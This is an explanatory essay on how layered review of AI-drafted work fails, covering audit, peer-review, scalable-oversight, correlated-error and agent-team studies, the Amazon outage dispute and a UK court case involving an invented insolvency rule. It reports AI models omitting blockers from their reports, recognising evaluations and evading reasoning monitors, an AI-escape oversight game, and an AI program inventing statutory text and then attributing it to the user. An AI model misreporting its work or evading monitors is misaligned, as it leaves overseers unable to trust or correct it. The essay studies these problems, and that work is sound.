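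The average rating fell only slightly, from 5.75 to 5.25, but most of the disagreement disappeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored the ratings, drawing all four people towards the middle. Two of the four never opened the paper. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their output. The fourth, who did consult the paper, thought the quality was lower and worried that the critique might be biased.

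A test with one paper and four people is too small to establish that AI critiques have this effect. The new reviewers may have been more moderate than the original ones, who also gave their ratings after the paper's authors had replied to criticism. As a crude check, if four people each drew a rating at random from the original four ratings, they would all agree about 7% of the time, even without a shared critique. A proper test would need many papers and a second group of reviewers who rated them without seeing the critiques.

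If the effect is real, a conference chair or an audit partner could easily mistake four similar ratings for four independent judgments. The usual precaution is to have reviewers record their own view before they read the critique. The same precaution would also suit the auditors in Wilks's experiment who heard the partner's view first.

Wang and colleagues did include another layer. An experienced conference official considered the new ratings, along with the original reviews and ChatGPT's comments on them, and rejected the paper again. But nobody knew what the right decision was, so the exercise can't show whether the extra layer caught any mistakes. None of these experiments measures how often a known error in an AI draft survives as the draft passes from a junior through two human reviewers.

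Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments that would come closer to audit work. Auditors would either evaluate a bank's allowance for bad loans themselves or prompt an AI system to do it. The first experiment would measure junior auditors' motivation afterwards, and the second would measure the quality of more senior auditors' judgment on a later task. Holmstrom and Peters predict that using AI will reduce both, partly because auditors have less control when they review the work instead of preparing it. If they are right, reviewing an AI-drafted workpaper could make a manager worse at reviewing a handmade one afterwards. Testing the whole chain of review would still require researchers to plant errors in AI drafts, pass the drafts up through real ranks, and vary what each reviewer knows about who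 did the work.

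## Experiments in which AI systems check other AI systems

Planting errors in drafts and sending the drafts up a real chain of human reviewers is slow and expensive. When AI systems do both the work and the checking, researchers can run the same chain dozens of times and change one layer at a time. They can then test parts of recursive oversight directly, and study the teams of AI agents that companies are starting to use for software and reports.

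### From book summaries to debate

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports an early test of layered checking on whole novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge the results quickly without having read the book, because they could check each summary against the summaries of smaller parts. The final summaries were sensible, but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

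A judge at the lowest level could compare a summary with the passage itself. Judges at higher levels had only other summaries to check against, so they could notice that a book summary contradicted a chapter summary, but not that the chapter summary had left out a major event, such as a murder. If the lowest-level judge missed an omission, it could therefore reach the book summary without any later judge being able to detect it.

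Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave people checking summaries a list of model-written criticisms. These people reported more flaws than those without the list, and based most of their reports on it. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions. Reports of serious flaws and factual errors also rose, but by less. People edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they adopted, either because the criticisms were good or because people accepted them without much thought. Counting reported flaws also doesn't reveal how many serious ones everybody missed.

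In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues replaced the human judge with a weaker language model. The judge either read a debate between two stronger models or questioned a single stronger model, a setup called "consultancy". In consultancy, the stronger model argued for the wrong answer half the time. On some tasks the stronger models could read an article that the judge could not.

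Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. But judges who saw a debate were not clearly more accurate than judges who answered alone without the article, and they were less accurate than judges who could read it. Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic about debate, though they say consultancy is probably easy to beat because half the consultants argue for the wrong answer.

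Consultancy matters for ordinary work because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. In earlier tests with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A commercial model isn't instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time, so it should mislead people less often. But a manager who questions only the model that wrote the draft still relies on that model to reveal evidence against its own draft.

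### Rating overseers and the models they oversee

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and opponent widens. Models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent. Each model received two Elo ratings, like those used in chess, one as overseer and one as opponent. An overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). An overseer with the same rating as its opponent therefore wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one time in eleven.

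Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. They then estimated how a model's rating in each game rises with its general ability. They expected the game rating to stay flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rise steadily, and level off once the model plays perfectly. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

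In the debate game and in a role-played scenario about an AI trying to escape from a laboratory, more capable models were better overseers but not noticeably better opponents. In Mafia, a party game in which five players try to identify a secret enemy, models improved in both roles, but faster as overseers. The exception was a game about finding hidden functions in computer code, where greater ability helped the opponent more than the overseer.

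### How many layers are best

In recursive oversight, adding layers between the first trusted overseer and the target model narrows the gap at each layer, but every layer has to succeed. Engels and colleagues multiply the layers' chances of success for every number of layers from 1 to 20 and choose the number with the highest result.

Suppose the target is 800 points above the first overseer, and game ratings rise point for point with general ability. Suppose also that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. The formula then gives these chances:

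| Layers | Chance that each layer succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Four layers are best here. By then the gaps between layers are already small, so each additional layer mainly adds another chance to fail, because this overseer would lose one time in eleven even against an equally capable opponent. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, one layer would be best, but it would succeed only about 1% of the time.

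Engels and colleagues applied the calculation to their own four games. With a target 400 points above the first overseer and the best number of layers, they estimate these success rates:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden functions in code | 10.0% |
| Escape scenario | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other three games, so the debate result is less impressive than it looks. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

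Engels and colleagues calculated these rates but only ran games with a single layer. In their code games, even the strongest opponents did not beat the weakest overseers significantly more than half the time. Multiplying the layers' chances also assumes that they are independent, but a failure low in a real chain could corrupt every overseer above it. The researchers also instructed the opponents to try to win. Most errors in an AI-drafted workpaper don't come from a system trying to defeat the reviewer, so the rates are more relevant to the control of very strong AI systems than to office review.

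### Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

An audit firm has more reason to worry about two models making the same honest mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, which mostly answered questions with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

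Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A firm that bought both would reasonably but mistakenly believe it had two independent opinions.

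Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after allowing for the fact that accurate models often agree because both are right. In the measure's simplest form, two models that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they match on 68%. If they actually match on 84%, they are halfway between unrelated and identical, and score 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each option. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

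The researchers also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from a large Llama model made by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

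The likely reason is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. A judge also rejects a right answer when its own answer is wrong, which is why judges in the study by Kim and colleagues underrated models more accurate than themselves. A weak AI reviewer can therefore create extra work by objecting to sound drafts from a stronger one.

A less accurate overseer can still be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already practised the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing the smaller models' 79.2%. The gains were greater where the two models' initial mistakes differed more. This supports the hope behind recursive oversight that a system can become better than its supervisor, as long as the two don't share too many blind spots.

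### What this means for a firm

Suppose an AI system's drafts contain 100 errors, and a checking model works out each of those items from scratch, compares its answer with the draft, and gets 60 of them wrong too. If 60% of its wrong answers match the draft's, 36 errors pass unflagged. If only a third match, 20 do. The other wrong answers differ from the draft, so they at least alert a person to look at the item.

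Using a model from another company helps, but less than one might expect, and the same may be true of adding more models. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview from any of the 20 employers, but in the simulation around 20% got none. Some of these were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible ranking would put near the bottom, so not all of this overlap is error.

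A firm choosing a checking model should care less about its overall accuracy than about how many of the drafting model's errors it catches. A less accurate model could catch more of them. The firm can find out by running both models on old files with known errors and counting the errors that both miss.

It should not apply the 60% figure directly, because these studies used multiple-choice questions and older models. Two models are much less likely to invent the same court case than to pick the same wrong option out of three, though they may well both misunderstand when a sale belongs in next year's accounts. A checker that opens the shipping record also has evidence that the drafting model may never have used.

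### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

Errors can also survive because each checker leaves them to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a manager agent split a programming job into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The researchers repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

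One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget allowed treatment for only 14 patients, so a program that stayed within it could catch at most half of the cases. Catching 27 cases, enough to meet the 95% goal, would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

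With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than a single agent's programs, by an average of 59 percentage points, a difference of 16 to 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. More capable models did not always have wider gaps. In the task of building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

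Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. They had another Claude model read the records of each run. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they knew about it. On average across the models, a single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted repair, the difference was about 4 points and could be due to chance.

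The evidence is weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The researchers also gave each run's outcome to the model that read the records. This could have influenced what that model counted as neglect, although it had to support every finding with a quotation.

They then tried several ways of organising the teams:

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis gap |
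|---|---|
| A reviewer must approve each part | Did not close it |
| The reviewer must also consider the safety of the whole system | Did not close it |
| Every coding agent is responsible for overall safety | Did not close it |
| Coding agents must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close it |
| All agents share a group chat | Narrowed it for two models |
| The manager writes a safety specification | Narrowed it modestly and inconsistently |
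| One coding agent becomes safety lead | Closed it for three models, with uneven results for two |
| Safety lead and written specification together | Closed it reliably |

Having each part approved is the change most like ordinary layered review, and it failed whether separate reviewers, fellow coders or the manager gave the approval. A reviewer can approve a part that works as specified even though the assembled program misses patients. The rule about reporting concerns has a similar weakness, because an agent that never runs the whole program may have no concern to report.

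The safety lead was one of the coding agents. It had to make sure the whole program was safe, and it could run the program and change any file. An audit partner has similar authority but usually sees the work only in summary. The written specification worked differently. It hardly affected how often teams tested the program, but it seems to have encouraged more cautious choices.

Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents wrote consulting proposals, some in response to ethically dubious requests. With one older model, teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. Most of the newer models showed smaller gaps.

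All the teams used Claude models. The researchers treated the single agent's choice as the right one, but someone who cared more about the budget might prefer some of the teams' programs. Developers also often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, since an agent that freely rewrites other agents' files can cause harm.

### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

An agent that runs into a problem may not report it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception," though such an omission misleads a reviewer whether or not the model has anything like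 an intention to deceive.

This is direct evidence against assuming that AI preparers report their doubts to reviewers. If an agent testing forty invoices can't open one bank statement and doesn't mention this in its report, the senior reviewing the work has no reason to look for the statement. The problem is at least partly fixable, since OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions. The increase in omissions over an earlier model also doesn't measure how often they happen in everyday work.

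If models behave better when they recognise a test, the results may be too favourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

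A missing bank statement is easier to detect than sabotage, because the reviewer doesn't need to rely on the agent's account or reasoning. The software that gives the agent access to files can log every failed request, and the senior can compare the log with the report.

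## Records from hiring, research and software

A senior who has an agent's log can see which files the agent did not open. Most reviewers have only the finished work, and they judge the care behind it partly by how it looks. Researchers can test whether that still makes sense with data from one freelance job site, which recorded the text, the time its author spent on it and how the work turned out.

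### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used the site's internal records to study about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. The jobs were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and drew 2.7 million applications.

The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the average was about a minute and a half. This measure can include time when the worker wasn't reading, so they excluded times above 12 minutes. They also excluded times under four seconds.

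To measure tailoring, they had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood how hard the task was. The other four were general, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific criteria counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. The total ran from 0 to 18. In a small comparison, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

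Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote a more tailored one. This held even among applications by the same person. Tailoring and time also both predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. The table compares that period with the months from late March 2024:

| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
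| Average time per application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as a typical step up in tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for 3 more points of tailoring | 5 percentage points | None |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for twice the time | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

Care still predicted good work, but employers could no longer see it in the proposal. Even before ChatGPT, tailoring had been useful in large part because it showed that a worker had spent time on the proposal. When Galdin and Silbert compared workers who had spent equal time, the link between tailoring and jobs rated five stars shrank by 41%.

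In April 2023, the site added a tool that wrote proposals at the click of a button, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Its proposals averaged 11.9 points. Workers who spent longer on a proposal made with the tool got lower scores, perhaps because they replaced some of the generated text with their own. Scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer helped employers predict who would do the job well.

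This is close to the Bayes example, in which polish became equally common in careful and careless work. The later results come from only 1,659 hired workers, but that is enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, which is a harder problem than the sample size.

Also, almost no applicant on Freelancer.com had worked for the employer before. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the facts visible on a worker's profile, such as reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. When they simulated a market in which proposals carried no information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. A manager who has worked with a junior for two years would lose less from such a change. The manager could also log the junior's time on each workpaper, though juniors would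 soon learn to inflate it by leaving the file open.

### Manuscripts that read well

Scientific papers allow a similar test, with peer reviewers in place of employers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. To find those probably written with AI, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in versions of those earlier abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5.

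They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. As a rough test of quality, they checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they showed such signs. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, so it doesn't depend on which preprints reached a journal in time.

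Reviewers could treat complex prose as a bad sign only if they knew which papers involved AI, and the managers in the consulting experiment couldn't tell. When papers written with and without AI are mixed together, the two patterns partly cancel out. Kusumegi and colleagues say their method almost certainly misses authors who edited the AI's text heavily. The papers it flags may therefore come disproportionately from authors who changed little, in which case the reversal reflects careless use of AI more than AI use in general. The study doesn't establish that AI caused the reversal, and its data end in mid-2024, before much stronger models came out.

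Complex, fluent English was never a fair measure of care, because it comes more easily to native speakers. Authors who started using AI posted between 36% and 60% more papers than similar authors who didn't, depending on the archive. In two of the three archives, the increase was nearly 90% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. As fluency becomes a weaker sign of care, authors who write in a second language are less disadvantaged. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may instead rely on the author's reputation and university, which would disadvantage lesser-known authors and those at less prestigious universities.

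The study gives some reason to think people still consult sources. After Bing added an AI chat in February 2023, visitors from Bing to one large preprint archive opened books there about 26% more often, relative to visitors from Google. Authors who adopted AI also cited more books and slightly newer work. Neither finding shows that a given author read what they cited, because the data on visitors and the data on authors are separate.

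### What workers say about hiding doubts

Records of finished work can't show which doubts a worker kept quiet about. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for evidence of such doubts in 1,250 interviews about AI at work. An AI system had conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each, and Anthropic had published them. The researchers had a language model sort the transcripts by what AI use might hide from colleagues, such as a worker's uncertainty or how much effort the work took.

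The possibility that AI could hide a worker's uncertainty came up in 30.4% of the interviews, or about 380. AI created or allowed the concealment in 93.2% of these, which is about 28% of all interviews. The worker mentioned the concealment explicitly in only 11% of the 380. In the rest, the worker described something that could have this effect, such as turning to AI when stuck. Some of those workers may also have told their manager about the difficulty.

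The individual accounts show how people can resolve a doubt with AI before a reviewer hears about it. One medical student asked an AI tool questions they were "too nervous to ask in real life", and sometimes used it to check a diagnosis before presenting the case to a senior doctor. This may well have improved the student's presentation. But the senior doctor didn't learn what the student had been unsure about, and so had no reason to explain it.

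People hid their AI use from some colleagues but not others. A software developer said that the developers shared their AI methods openly with each other but "completely hide it from management". This developer had finished a piece of work in 16 minutes and kept quiet about it to get a long weekend. In an office like that, a developer's peers know more about how the work was done than the manager who approves it.

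Workers were more careful about where their work came from. In interviews that raised whether a worker could stand behind the result, workers checked citations or refused to sign unverified material more often than they let it through, by about 14 to 10. Among scientists the ratio was 9 to 1. One scientist said that about half the time the AI gave quotations that didn't exist, and that expert readers would notice. People seem to check what someone else might catch, and it is very hard for a reader to notice that a doubt has been left out.

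The interview participants came from paid online panels and described their own behaviour to a chatbot, so nobody observed them at work. Two people coded 50 of the transcripts by hand, and each agreed with the model on roughly 84% of judgments about whether a theme was present and how explicitly. Agreement was poor on the theme of where work came from, so the ratios for checking sources are less certain than the figures on uncertainty.

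### Removing the signs of AI

Some reviewers try to spot AI text by signs such as overused words and frequent dashes, and workers know this. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people who used AI at work at least weekly, including an accountant, a trainee solicitor and several programmers. Many saw removing the traces of AI as a skill worth having.

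They had two kinds of reason, often both at once. Some wanted to avoid being judged, which makes sense given the penalties that can follow disclosure. The trainee solicitor didn't mention AI to older colleagues because she thought they would ask why she hadn't used books. Others found the AI's text bland or wrong for the purpose and rewrote it until it met their own standard. A marketing coordinator said she always looked over the output before passing it on.

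So to a reviewer, a draft without signs of AI could mean that nobody used AI, that someone carefully improved the AI's text, or that someone only removed the telltale words. A lecturer in the study avoided words such as "delves" in his own writing, which his university's guidelines list as signs of AI in student work. Removing such words takes some attention, but it doesn't require opening any of the draft's sources.

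Workers can also add signs of human effort. One person in the Berkeley transcripts edited AI-written reports into their own vocabulary and sometimes considered adding a grammatical mistake, so that colleagues would think a human had written them. An early-years teacher gave an AI system samples of her observations of children so that its reports to parents would sound like hers. She then worried that someone would notice the drop in quality if she wrote one herself. Small mistakes and a familiar writing style used to be fairly good evidence of who wrote something, but both are now easy to produce.

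Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 people in December 2024 and January 2025. That sample is too small to show how common any of this is, but the interviews show that a reviewer who relies on spotting AI text will mostly catch people who didn't edit it.

### An AI reviewer and the people above it

In software, a "pull request" is a proposed code change that a project's maintainer can accept, or "merge". In February 2025, the code-hosting site GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which reads a pull request and comments on possible bugs and improvements before or alongside a human reviewer. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 who didn't, across nearly a million pull requests over two years.

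The maintainers with an AI reviewer handled about 10% more pull requests and went through about 14% more comments on each. Submissions from people jumped in the first month, possibly because contributors expected quick feedback, and later fell below the level in the comparison group. Submissions from automated accounts kept rising.

People also submitted smaller pull requests, with about 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer files. A small change is easier to check, but a reviewer who sees a feature in six pieces may never consider how the pieces work together.

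Review of people's pull requests sped up a little. At any given moment, maintainers were about 4% more likely to merge a person's pull request that Copilot had reviewed than a pull request it had not reviewed. For Copilot-reviewed pull requests from automated accounts, the chance was about 21% lower. The second figure is hard to interpret because the comparison group included pull requests from both people and automated accounts. Maintainers may be slower to merge automated changes whether or not an AI reviewer has commented.

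Maintainers also chose when to start using Copilot Reviewer. If they started when a project was getting busy, the study would overstate how much work the tool created. The study measured how quickly maintainers merged code, but not how many defects turned up in it later.

It also provides little evidence about AI agents that write whole pull requests, because agents accounted for only 1.7% of pull requests. Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules, such as updating a software component when a new version came out. An unknown share of the pull requests counted as human also contained AI-written code, since a person can paste it in and submit it under their own name.

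Schreiber and Tippe (2025), cited by Xu and colleagues, found that AI-generated code can pass its tests and still contain security weaknesses or be hard to maintain. Passing tests is a much better cue than neat formatting, but tests cover only what someone thought to check. In January 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because AI-generated reports were taking up a great deal of their time and few led to anything useful.

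### When engineers mostly review

Anthropic says that Claude writes most of the company's code, so its engineers write less code and review more. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 minutes a day reading a colleague's code, and AI makes the daily amount ten times as large. Reading it all at the same pace would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day.

The engineer could instead read faster, read only part of the code, or leave some of the checking to tests and other AI systems. Any of these could be reasonable, because much of the extra code may be routine and, as the earlier error model showed, weaker review can be enough when the drafter is very accurate.

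A colleague's approval may also be weaker evidence of code quality than before. If the author only skims what Claude wrote, the colleague may be the first person to read it closely, but may still review it as if the author already had. The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how often this happens, because an engineer may study generated code line by line or hardly look at it.

### The Amazon dispute

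In March 2026, a public argument began over whether Amazon had responded to this problem by requiring more senior approval. Amazon's shopping site had suffered several outages, one lasting nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted the meeting's briefing note, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, added in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

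Amazon denied this. It said that it had introduced no new approval requirement for engineers using AI, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed the scale of the damage on its own systems, which had let one engineer's mistake spread too far. It also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. *‘Proceed with caution’*, a Fortune article (Rogelberg, 2026), covers both the reported requirement and Amazon's denial.

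Further reports complicated both accounts. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) relays the Financial Times' claim that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. It also cites documents obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, internal documents described a temporary programme covering about 335 critical systems.

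The two sides may contradict each other less than they seem to. A draft note can contain a rule that the company never adopts. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written", since an engineer who follows an AI tool's advice but types every line has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. Still, the newspaper's account of the sign-off rule and Amazon's denial can't both describe what engineers had to do, and the published documents don't show which is right.

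Amazon's account of the wiki incident is useful evidence regardless of who is right about the rule. In that account, the engineer relied on a summary of a source and apparently didn't notice that the source was out of date. A colleague reviewing the resulting change could have read every line without learning where the idea came from.

### What a senior's signature could restore

Suppose a company required a senior engineer to approve juniors' AI-assisted changes. In the earlier error model, an AI draft still had 4.4 errors per 100 items after passing an inattentive junior and two relaxed reviewers, compared with 1.5 in the human chain. Adding a senior who caught 30% of the remaining errors would lower the figure only to 3.1. To get back to 1.5, the senior would have to catch about two thirds of the remaining errors, and experienced auditors in experiments seldom found more than half. If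 the junior went back to catching 70% of the AI's errors, the figure would fall to 1.5 without an extra reviewer.

So the rule would work best if it changed what the junior did. A junior who expects the senior to ask how a change works has a reason to find out beforehand, but one who expects only a signature may check even less, because someone more experienced will be looking at it anyway.

Seniors would also need time to review the work. If a senior has five juniors who each submit six AI-assisted changes a day, spending fifteen minutes on each change would take seven and a half hours. Some of those approvals would soon become a formality. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, an article on a local news site, reports a similar worry from Amazon's top security engineer, who argues that human approval breaks down under repetition. This is one engineer's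 opinion at second hand, but it is consistent with the workload estimated above.

Another weakness of a rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes is that the junior has to admit to using AI. The developer with the 16-minute task presumably would not have done so. A company can avoid this by choosing changes for extra review based on the damage they could do. The temporary programme for Amazon's critical systems reportedly worked this way. After a separate incident in December 2025, Amazon's cloud division also said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to the systems that customers use), according to The Stack. Neither measure, as described, depends on who or what wrote the code.

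Amazon's later guidance for its engineers fits this approach. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presents a revised description of the job that puts outcomes ahead of the choice of tools. Outcomes are a sensible way to judge an engineer over a year, when they are known. But a senior reviewer who has to approve a change this afternoon doesn't know its outcome yet, and needs some evidence of how the engineer arrived at the change.

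A short conversation could supply that evidence. In the wiki case, a senior who asked "How do you know this is right?" might have heard that the AI tool said so. The obvious next step would have been to check the date on the wiki page.

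## Court cases and consulting reports that passed several reviewers

In March 2026, a senior associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons did not ask how a junior colleague knew that an insolvency rule was right, and the rule turned out not to exist. She had good reason to ask, because she had never managed to find the rule herself and it answered a judge's query exactly. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Judge Mullen (2026) quoted enough of the junior's chats with an AI program, and of the firm's internal messages, for a reader to follow the invented rule through each layer of review.

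### How the rule got into a letter

An insolvency practitioner was moving to a new firm, and his replacements made a routine application to the High Court in London to transfer his cases in a single order. Their draft order would also have released him from liability for his work as a liquidator. On 20 March the court office passed on Judge Mullen's question about what power the court had to grant that release, since the Insolvency Act contains no express one.

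The junior, a recently qualified solicitor whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, asked an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program's first answer relied on a rule that actually covers inspecting court files. The junior then suggested rule 12.37, the rule named on the application, and the program replied that its fifth paragraph expressly covered release. When the junior asked for the exact words, the program produced two clauses in the style of a statute. It added that the wording might not be accurate and that the junior should check it on the government's legislation website.

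The real paragraph covers only who may apply when one of the people being replaced is an administrator. Anyone who opened it would have seen the problem at once, but nothing in the record suggests that the junior opened it. The first assumption, that *the preparer consulted the sources*, was already false before any reviewer was involved.

The junior emailed the invented words to the senior associate in bold type, without mentioning the AI program or its warning. The senior associate had reasons to believe them. She had once searched the Insolvency Act for such a power and found none, but this rule was in a separate set of regulations, and she knew that courts had granted release before. She concluded that the junior had found something she had missed, and asked for a letter setting out "the Rule you've found".

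The assumption that visible quality reflects care was wrong here. Mullen accepted that supervisors might expect a qualified solicitor to quote a statute only after finding the words in an authoritative source. A paragraph number and a block of statutory wording used to be good evidence that someone had copied the text from somewhere.

### Two approvals, then a change

The junior had the program draft the letter on 30 March and sent it to both supervisors. The rest took less than three hours:

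| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after noon | The junior sends the draft to the senior associate and the partner |
| 1.10pm | The partner replies that the documents look "good to go" |
| 2.10pm | The senior associate says the letter is "fine" |
| 2.27pm | The junior asks the program again for the rule's exact words |
| 2.42pm | The program's last reply recommends copying the real text from the official website |
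| 2.51pm | The junior sends the letter to the court |

The partner, a solicitor for more than 25 years, later said he had taken the quotation at face value. The senior associate said she had given the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it. The assumption that *the layers do not all miss the same errors* failed here. A client told that two senior lawyers had approved the letter would have thought both had checked the rule, when neither had.

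Her explanation resembles the findings of the second-checker experiments, in which people relaxed their checking most when they could see a reliable colleague's result. But she had accepted the rule ten days earlier, so she might have missed the error even if the partner had never seen the letter.

The junior's questions after 2.10pm suggest doubt. The program repeated the invented words and again advised checking them. When the junior asked it to look up the rule, it could not retrieve the text. The junior then asked where the quotation had come from, and the program replied that it came from the junior's own message. The junior had mentioned the supposed power when asking for the letter, but only because the program had invented it on 20 March, so the program was attributing its own invention to the junior.

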